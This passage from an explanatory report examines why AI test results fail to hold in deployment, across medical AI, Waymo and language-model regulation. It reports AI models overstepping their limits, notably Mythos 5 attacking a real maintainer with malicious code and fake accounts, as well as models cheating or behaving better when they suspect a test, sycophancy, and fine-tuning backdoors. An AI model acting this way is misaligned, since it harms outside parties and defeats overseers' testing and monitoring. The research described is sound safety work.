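For language models, the user supplies the input, so a change of users can matter more than a change of place. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people a description of a medical problem, drawn from a set of ten, and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told a control group to use whatever source they liked. They also gave the scenarios to the models directly.

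| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | Below 44.2% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group on either question. The same software therefore seemed either very good at naming conditions or no help at all, depending on who described the symptoms.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often left out details or got them wrong, and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers, according to a summary in Nature Asia (2026). A patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters may not mention it unless the model asks. When the researchers tested the models alone, the scenario already contained the relevant details.

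The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the gap is today. They are still relevant to proposals to license medical AI through board exams, because an exam that gives the model a complete case leaves out the step where these conversations went wrong. Bean and colleagues found that simulated conversations also failed to predict the problem, so replacing the public with a second language model would not have fixed the test.

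### Nine years of the same predictions

Patients can also change while the hospital, staff and software stay the same. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from records of US veterans' hospitals to predict which patients would suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital. They left the models unchanged and checked their predictions over the next nine years.

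All seven models continued to rank patients by risk about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated how high the risk was. The overestimate kept growing in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Changes in how often kidney damage occurred explained much of the error.

A doctor who wants to see the ten sickest patients first needs only a ranking, but a hospital that orders extra blood tests for everyone whose risk exceeds 10% needs accurate probabilities. If the model predicts 10% and the true figure has fallen to 6%, the hospital tests many people who don't need it. A developer who monitored only the AUC would miss this error, because the AUC measures only how well the model ranks patients.

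### What Waymo's review covered

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It sets performance criteria before launching a new software version and delays the launch if the software does not meet them, according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes one part of the review, in which engineers run a candidate version through simulated traffic conflicts and score it on collisions and serious injuries.

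Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out twelve criteria that Waymo uses in these reviews. Two of them bear on school buses:

- **Rules of the road.** Engineers turn each rule into requirements they can test, demand a minimum score on groups of scenarios, and compare the predicted rate of violations with a target for the most important rules.
- **Impeded progress.** The software must not stop improperly, get stranded or delay other vehicles too often.

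The two can conflict when a bus stops in the road. Favarò and colleagues explain the method but don't give the targets or the results for any particular release.

### Stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In mid-September 2025, Waymo widely deployed a release dated 20 August. Some of its cars then began driving on while the lights were still flashing, after first slowing or stopping for the bus as they should. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, reports in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that one car in Atlanta drove around the front of a bus and down its far side, close to children who were getting off.

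Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way.

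Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known event on 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company corrected all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. It declared a recall in December.

Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, or some 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the wide deployment and the end of the update. That is one citation per 1.5 million miles. The rate per encounter is more informative, because the cars could break this rule only when they met a stopped bus. If that happened 3,000 times, they received one citation per 250 encounters, and the violation rate may have been higher because not every violation leads to a citation. Collision statistics would not have shown these violations.

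In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for all its tests and simulations of this behaviour, and for the number of times each car had met a stopped bus. The answers could help show whether the review before release included such encounters and what kind of gap this was. If the tests contained too few buses, their inputs differed from those in the field. If they contained plenty of buses but ended as soon as the car had stopped, they measured the wrong outcome, because the cars usually stopped correctly.

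Incidents continued after the correction. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus, and its software sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The car then drove past because the assistant wrongly answered "No". NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigators, notes that five other vehicles passed the same bus.

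Two months earlier, Waymo (2025) had announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme and the way it manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed policies and training, visited the site for several days and confirmed that both programmes followed industry best practice. That finding can be correct, but like a capability-maturity level, it concerns how people work and doesn't measure how often they give the wrong answer.

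In November 2026 NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had come after Waymo said the update was complete. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools in Austin documented 19 violations and schools in Atlanta documented six. Waymo responds that it has had no school bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

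### What an assessor could have caught

An assessor using a readiness scale would have had a fair chance of noticing different inputs, some chance of noticing different users, and very little chance of noticing a wrong outcome.

| Cause | Example | Rule that could reveal it | How the gap could survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different inputs | Badly lit rooms in Thai clinics | NASA's level 7, which requires a trial in the actual setting | The inputs change slowly at a site that looks the same |
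| Different users | Patients describing their own symptoms | Browne and Bailey's gate for human readiness | Staff stand in for the public during the trial |
| Wrong outcome | Sepsis defined by billing codes | A review of requirements, as in MLTRL | Every later test uses the same definition |

The Thai problem is the easiest to catch, because a trial in two or three ordinary clinics would have revealed the lighting problem within days. But an assessor who stopped at level 6 and accepted a well-equipped hospital as a "relevant" environment would have learned nothing about the clinics. The problem with the kidney models is harder to catch, because the models stayed in the same setting and nobody would have thought to apply NASA's heritage rule.

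Most readiness scales describe the test environment more carefully than the people in the test. Browne and Bailey require trained operators, which works for soldiers, but a company can't train everyone who might type symptoms into a chatbot. It can only recruit ordinary people for the trial, as Bean and colleagues did.

A wrongly defined outcome can go unnoticed even at the top level of a scale. By the time of the Michigan study, Epic's model was a finished product at hundreds of hospitals. Level 9 requires successful operation in the real setting, but success depends on how the outcome is defined. If a hospital had counted sepsis from billing codes, the model might have looked successful there too, and a longer trial would have produced more of the same misleading evidence. An MLTRL reviewer might have asked what the label meant, but only if she knew enough about sepsis to doubt it.

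Waymo's August release falls somewhere in between. Under MLTRL, the changed software would have gone back for integration tests. Those tests would have helped if someone had thought to include a case in which the car stops for a bus and then determines that it is in the way.

### When test results carried over

Epic's second attempt went much better. The company released a new sepsis model in 2022 and trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes. Hospitals can also fine-tune it on their own records before they switch it on. Epic's internal tests gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 encounters at four health systems:

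| Health system | AUC in use | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The old model, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the new model's AUC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03.

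Epic's tests therefore predicted the AUC in the field quite well, but the same alert threshold does not catch the same share of cases at each hospital. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, while Michigan has to lower it to 14 to catch as many. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because these patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Doctors could see the alerts, which may have influenced whom they tested and treated. Every site had fine-tuned the model, so nobody knows how it would have performed without fine-tuning.

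An FDA-authorised sepsis tool is a smaller success. *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.85 on the patients its developers used to build it, 0.80 on other patients in an internal check and 0.81 in an external check. The AUC therefore fell when the developers tested the tool on new patients, but it did not fall further in the external check.

The broadest evidence on this side comes from image recognition. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models on data like their training data and on data from elsewhere, including satellite pictures and wildlife camera photographs. Models that did better on the familiar data nearly always did better on the unfamiliar data. The relationship held across model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training.

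A straight-line relationship between test and field scores helps people choose between models, but a certifier also needs to know how high the field scores will be. Suppose three runway detectors score 90%, 94% and 98% in the test, and 72%, 80% and 88% at new airports. The points lie on a straight line, and the best detector in the test is also the best at the new airports. An authority that required 90% in service would still have been wrong to approve any of them. To use the line, it would first have to measure a few models at the new airports.

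Miller and colleagues also found weaker relationships, for instance in tissue slides from different hospitals and in some artificially distorted pictures. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney, Lin and colleagues describe cases in which the model with the better test score did worse elsewhere. They suggest that earlier studies missed such cases partly because of how those studies selected their models. The two runway detectors, one relying on painted markings and the other on mown grass, can also have identical test scores, which is another reason not to trust the line.

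### The MASAI trial

The strongest success is MASAI, a randomised trial of breast cancer screening in Sweden. An earlier version of its software had already done well on old mammograms. *Stand-Alone Artificial Intelligence for Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (Rodríguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) compared that version with 101 radiologists on 2,652 examinations. The software's AUC was 0.84 and the radiologists' average was 0.81.

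The software in the trial assisted radiologists by giving each mammogram a risk score and marking suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the mammograms, and two read those with the highest scores. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. More than 105,000 women took part.

| | With the software | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
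| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the figures in the first row in 2025 and also reported a 44% reduction in the number of readings. A higher detection rate could be misleading by itself, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The second row, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in 2026, addresses part of that concern by counting cancers that appear between screenings, which include the ones that screening missed. The difference between 1.55 and 1.76 is too small to prove an improvement, but the result showed that the new arrangement was not worse by more than the margin the researchers had set in advance.

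MASAI avoided all three causes of a gap between test and field results. The mammograms came from the screening programme that would use the software, the radiologists were the software's real users, and the researchers counted cancers instead of agreement with an earlier reading. Epic's second model, which had a good AUC, had two of these advantages, local data and a better definition of sepsis, that were missing from the version with disappointing results at Michigan.

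So the successes do not show that a good laboratory score is enough. In MASAI, the laboratory score gave the researchers a reason to run the trial, but the evidence about patients came from the trial itself. The trial took years because the researchers had to wait for cancers to appear between screenings. Few developers could repeat such a trial for every new version of their software.

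## Test and field results when the model is changed or recognises the test

Breast screening software can stay the same for the years a trial takes, but a general-purpose language model rarely does. Its developer updates it, customers fine-tune it for their own work, and the company that runs it changes the servers and the standing instructions. People therefore often use a version that nobody has tested in exactly that form. Some models can also recognise a test, so test results may not hold in ordinary use even when the version is the same.

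### Ten examples that undo safety training

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and safety tests measure how often the models comply anyway. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues examined whether models still refuse after further training. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and, through the fine-tuning service OpenAI offers its customers, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to grade the answers.

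Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples raised the share of harmful answers from 1.8% to 88.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, at a cost of less than 20 cents, and from 0.3% to 50% in Llama 2. A customer who trains on such examples presumably wants a harmful model, but harmless data also had an effect. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, raised the share from about 5% to over 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from under 1% to about 16% in Llama 2.

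Suppose a bank fine-tunes a chatbot on thousands of polite replies to its customers. The developer's safety results come from tests of the model before the bank changed it, and the bank may test only whether the new replies are polite and accurate. MLTRL's rule on changed components would require a new review only if the bank followed MLTRL.

### Insecure code and unrelated answers

Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as dangerous advice or the view that AI should rule over people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a larger set of questions, the fine-tuned model gave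 misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but with requests in which the user explained that the code was for a security class. That model did not show the effect. A tester who looked only at the two models' code would find security holes in both and would have no reason to expect that one of them also gave dangerous advice.

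In a further experiment, the training data contained insecure code only when the request included a tag with the word "deployment". The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the tag was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it wasn't. Anyone who tested the model without knowing about the tag would have seen almost no misaligned answers.

Other teams soon reproduced the broad effect. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about sport, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. They found the effect even in a model with half a billion parameters. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it. The size of the effect depends on the model and the data, and in the original study it was weaker with 500 different examples than with 6,000.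 Narrow fine-tuning can leave general behaviour intact or damage it badly, so the developer has to test the resulting model to find out.

The exact percentages may also be out of date. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By their measure, 44% of the effects had largely disappeared in newer models and another 34% had weakened. Susceptibility to prompts designed to defeat safety training had weakened but not disappeared. An assessor therefore can't rely on a study of GPT-3.5 Turbo to determine how fine-tuning affects a current model.

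### The GPT-4o update

Developers' own updates can also cause problems. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, which had been available in ChatGPT for almost a year. The update combined several changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI described the checks it ran before release in a later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI released the new version because of the test and trial results.

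Over the weekend it became clear that the new version was much more sycophantic, praising bad ideas and encouraging people's anger and doubts. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. The company's early assessment was that changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the problem, and that the new reward had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

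The trial used real users in the real product, which is as realistic as a readiness scale can require. Its weakness was that it measured approval over a short period. People often like flattery at first, so such a trial will favour a model that flatters them. The testers' unease was the best warning OpenAI had, but it had no score.

### Faults in the servers

A model's answers can get worse even when nobody has touched the model. In August 2025 users began to complain about Anthropic's Claude. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, Anthropic traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the systems that run it:

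- From 5 August, some requests went to servers configured for much longer documents. This affected 0.8% of requests to one model at first, but a routine change to the way the company shared out traffic raised the figure to 16% in the worst hour.
- A misconfiguration on some servers occasionally made very unlikely words likely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers.
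- A fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for a particular chip, sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where problems had occurred. Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on the servers that customers use.

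An inspector who compared the model's file with an approved copy would have found no difference. For the helicopter weight estimator, engineers set a stricter check, requiring the installed network to match the trained one bit for bit. That is practical for a small network on a known aircraft computer, but much harder for a model that runs on several kinds of chip in data centres that operators constantly adjust.

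### A test that the model can recognise

All these gaps arise because something differs between testing and use, and a thorough enough test of the right version could find them. But test evidence has a further weakness if the model can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

A valve responds to the pressure inside it, whether the pressure comes from a test bench or a pipeline. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that responded to emissions tests, and investigators could look for the instructions that made it do so. A language model can learn to respond to signs of a test in its input without anyone intending it, and nobody can find this behaviour by reading the parameters. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 complete records of tests and asked whether each came from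 a test or from ordinary use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the records from each of six groups of tests, largely from obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

Models also raise the possibility that they are being tested without being prompted to. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. The highest figure comes from *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models before release. It reported that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend.

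This can make a clean test record much less informative. As with the runway detector, 1,000 independent tests without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.3%. If an assessor excludes the 96% of tests in which the model considered that it might be in a test, 40 remain, and the bound rises to about 7%. More tests of the same kind would lower the bound again, but only if the remaining cases resemble ordinary use in other respects.

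Setting those tests aside may be too cautious, because a model can suspect a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise. Write $s$ for the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test and $t$ for the share of real cases in which it does. Let $a$ be its failure rate when it suspects a test and $b$ its rate when it does not. If the cases are otherwise alike,

$$R_{\text{test}} = s\,a + (1-s)\,b, \qquad R_{\text{use}} = t\,a + (1-t)\,b$$

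and the difference is

$$R_{\text{use}} - R_{\text{test}} = (s-t)(b-a)$$

With $s = 96\%$, $t = 0$, $a = 0$ and $b = 5\%$, the model fails 0.2% of the time in tests and 5% of the time in use. The difference disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings, or if suspicion does not change its behaviour. UK AISI's 96% is an estimate of $s$ alone, so a certifier can't calculate the size of the difference from it.

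### Does suspicion change behaviour?

Several experiments try to measure the second factor, $b-a$. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) explains why researchers have to measure it separately. A model's internal activity can differ between tests and ordinary use without any change in its output, and a superficial feature of the prompt can change its output.

One method is to change the model's internal activity. Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had become stronger during alignment training, some of them associated with fake or suspicious content, and weakened them while the model ran. In some cases the model then mentioned tests much less often and misbehaved more, according to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) describes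 similar experiments, where changing the internal signal altered how often models complied with harmful requests. These results suggest that suspicion of being tested caused some of the good behaviour, although weakening a pattern for "suspicious content" might also make a model less wary of real dangers.

A simpler method is to tell the model it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and the comparison covers a single task, so peralice calls it very tentative.

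OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. They compared how six models handled similar decisions about warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions.

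The two findings may be compatible, because the line that peralice added also gave a clue to the test's purpose. A model that guesses the purpose correctly can give the testers what they want, but one that mistakes a test of caution for a test of speed may fail it. In that case $b-a$ is negative and the system looks less safe in the test than it is in use, so a certifier can't assume that tests always make systems look safer than they are.

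In *SayDo* (2026), a test of language models that control robots, one model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse the hazardous task of pouring a liquid. It then wrongly guessed that the testers probably wanted the liquid poured, and poured it. Over the whole study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, one of the models tested, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. Suspicion may not explain that difference, since an obvious hazard could make a model both more suspicious and more careful, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence of suspicion on outcomes.

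Developers don't always publish how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit records for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

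### The July incident at UK AISI

Models can also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026 UK AISI was measuring how well seven models could break into a simulated computer network. It had given them access to the open internet, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, the models acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 10 were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

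In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. An error in the instructions partly encouraged such behaviour, because it sometimes made the task look impossible by permitted means. But the model also went beyond its task in some runs with correct instructions.

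During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether better evidence that they were real would have stopped it. On long tasks, a model works from a summary because the full record grows too long to keep. The researchers added to this summary up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model carry on from each edited summary, with simulated tools that could not reach the internet, or asked it directly about the attack.

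With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in circumstances where, when questioned, they answered that attacking would cause harm. The size of this discrepancy depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear discrepancy in three models. Still, the result is a reason for caution about licensing models based on their answers, since Mythos 5 could have answered questions about the ethics of the attack correctly and still carried it out.

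Järviniemi and colleagues also wanted to know whether the incident was a freak event. They built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
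| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

The newer Anthropic models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret. In 89% of runs it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network.

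Much of this evidence comes from the reasoning that models write out as they work, which developers also use to monitor them in service. Mythos 5's reasoning often justified the attack with poor arguments that the target was simulated, and a monitor that accepted those arguments could miss the problem. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Monitoring after release is therefore a less certain way to make up for weak tests than it might appear.

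### Tests built from real conversations

If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, developers can build tests from real conversations instead. In the formula above, this brings $s$ closer to $t$. Williams and colleagues take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user message. The unreleased model being tested writes the next reply. An automated grader then counts how often the replies show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about a tool. The researchers use these rates to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, then check the forecasts by applying the same grader to its real conversations.

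The simulated conversations looked about as natural to GPT-5.2 as real ones:

| Source | Identified as a test when asked | Model raised an alignment test unprompted |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |

The simulation's predicted rates of misbehaviour also correlated strongly with the actual rates across three releases. Where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before, did so in 7. However, for GPT-5.4 the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates hardly changed.

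One forecast was far too low. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. In a service that produces 100 million replies a day, that would mean 35,200 cases a day instead of 1,700. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated system and the real one, and calculate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the two had matched. A certifier would want to see that figure confirmed in a later release before relying on it.

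Tools are the main difficulty in simulating agents, because an unreleased model must not change real files or send real messages during a simulation. For OpenAI's internal coding agent, the researchers had a second language model imitate the tools' responses. When the second model also had the original files and records of earlier responses, another model did no better than chance at telling the real run from the simulated one.

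OpenAI also paused internal use of a model that works on long tasks after several incidents, turned the incidents into tests, and found that better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use. Outside assessors have a harder time because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally can't get private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 as a substitute. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data.

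Real conversations are a poor guide to uses that don't exist yet. A model that has just gained access to a payment system will face requests that no earlier conversation contains. Very rare failures are also difficult, as they are in aviation, because a test may be too small to include one. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including a failure, but a service with 10 million conversations a day would average one every day.

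## Keeping an approval valid after the system changes

Even a good simulation tests only one version of a model, and the developer may replace that version within weeks. An authority that approves learned systems therefore needs a rule for when an approval stops being valid. The available rules differ in what triggers a new assessment and who decides.

| Rule | What triggers a new assessment | Who decides |
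|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, as in aviation | A new version | The authority |
| Expiry date, as on a doctor's licence | The date | Nobody has to |
| Change plan approved in advance | A change outside the plan, or a failed test | The developer first, then the authority |
| EU rule on substantial modification | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | Usually the developer first |
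| Monitoring | Too many failures in use | Whoever sets the alarm threshold |
| Safety case | A condition of the argument no longer holds | The developer and the authority that accepted the case |

Freezing the model makes every improvement difficult, while an expiry date lets the model change many times between checks. The other rules are meant to fall between these two.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

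The FDA assesses a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains. A manufacturer generally had to file again before making a significant change. Since 2023 the agency has also authorised predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer make certain changes without a new filing. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

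The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the agency reissued in August 2025, divides a plan into three parts:

- **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test.
- **Modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and inform users. It includes the pass marks.
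- **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests will control the risks.

Every change has to stay within the device's intended use. A plan can cover new makes of scanner, so the developer of the chest X-ray model could have prepared for hospital B before selling to it.

The manufacturer first decides whether a change is in the plan. If it is, and it passes the protocol, the manufacturer records it and releases the new version without asking the FDA. If the retrained model misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new filing, and so will most changes to the plan itself. A manufacturer that departs from its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the product.

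When the company next files, the FDA does not intend to review again whether the changes made under the plan were adequate. The approval therefore depends heavily on how good the protocol's tests are and whether the company carries them out properly.

### Fibresolve, before and after its plan

Fibresolve, software from the Californian company Imvaria, examines CT scans of the lungs for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease that is hard to distinguish from some 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised it in 2024 as an aid for specialists.

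The evidence was mixed. Among the 137 test patients with the required type of scan, Fibresolve found 55% of the cases of the disease, compared with 20% for a panel of experts. But it also wrongly flagged 18% of the patients with other diseases, compared with 5% for the experts. In its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the FDA disagreed with the study's choice of endpoints and saw only a "small probable benefit". It also worried that the scans, from 2005 to 2018, might not represent modern equipment, so it required a further study after release.

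In November 2025 the FDA cleared a change plan for the device. The plan, summarised in FDA (2025), permits three kinds of change: a different model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs alongside the scan. Each new version must perform at least about as well as the one before.

Imvaria then developed a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, a paper written partly by company staff, compared the two versions on the same patients:

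| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases found, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Other diseases correctly left unflagged, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| Cases found, 137 patients with the required scans | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Other diseases correctly left unflagged, same 137 patients | 82.5% | 84.5% |

These improvements are small enough to be due to chance, but the protocol did not require an improvement. Version 2 had to meet the same overall targets as the original device and be no more than ten percentage points worse than version 1. It passed the ten-point test comfortably.

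The plan did what it was meant to do, but the comparison used the same 300 patients as the original study. The FDA had thought their scans might be out of date, so the comparison can't show how well either version reads modern scans. Reusing a test set also weakens it over time, because the company will tend to keep the versions that happen to do well on those patients.

A ten-point margin would be a weak safeguard if each version were compared only with its predecessor. Sensitivity, the share of cases found, could fall by three points with every update without any single update failing the test. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested version 2 against fixed minimums of 30% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity, the share of other patients left unflagged. Such minimums limit how far performance can fall over a series of updates.

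Few manufacturers use these plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 43 (5.4%) had a plan, according to Eglovitch's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (2026). The public records of 17% of the plans did not mention a modification protocol, which makes it hard for a hospital to know what tests an update has passed.

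The study did not identify what holds manufacturers back. One likely reason is that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee when applying for approval, and *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that developers of innovative AI often can't foresee them.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. The provider must repeat this assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

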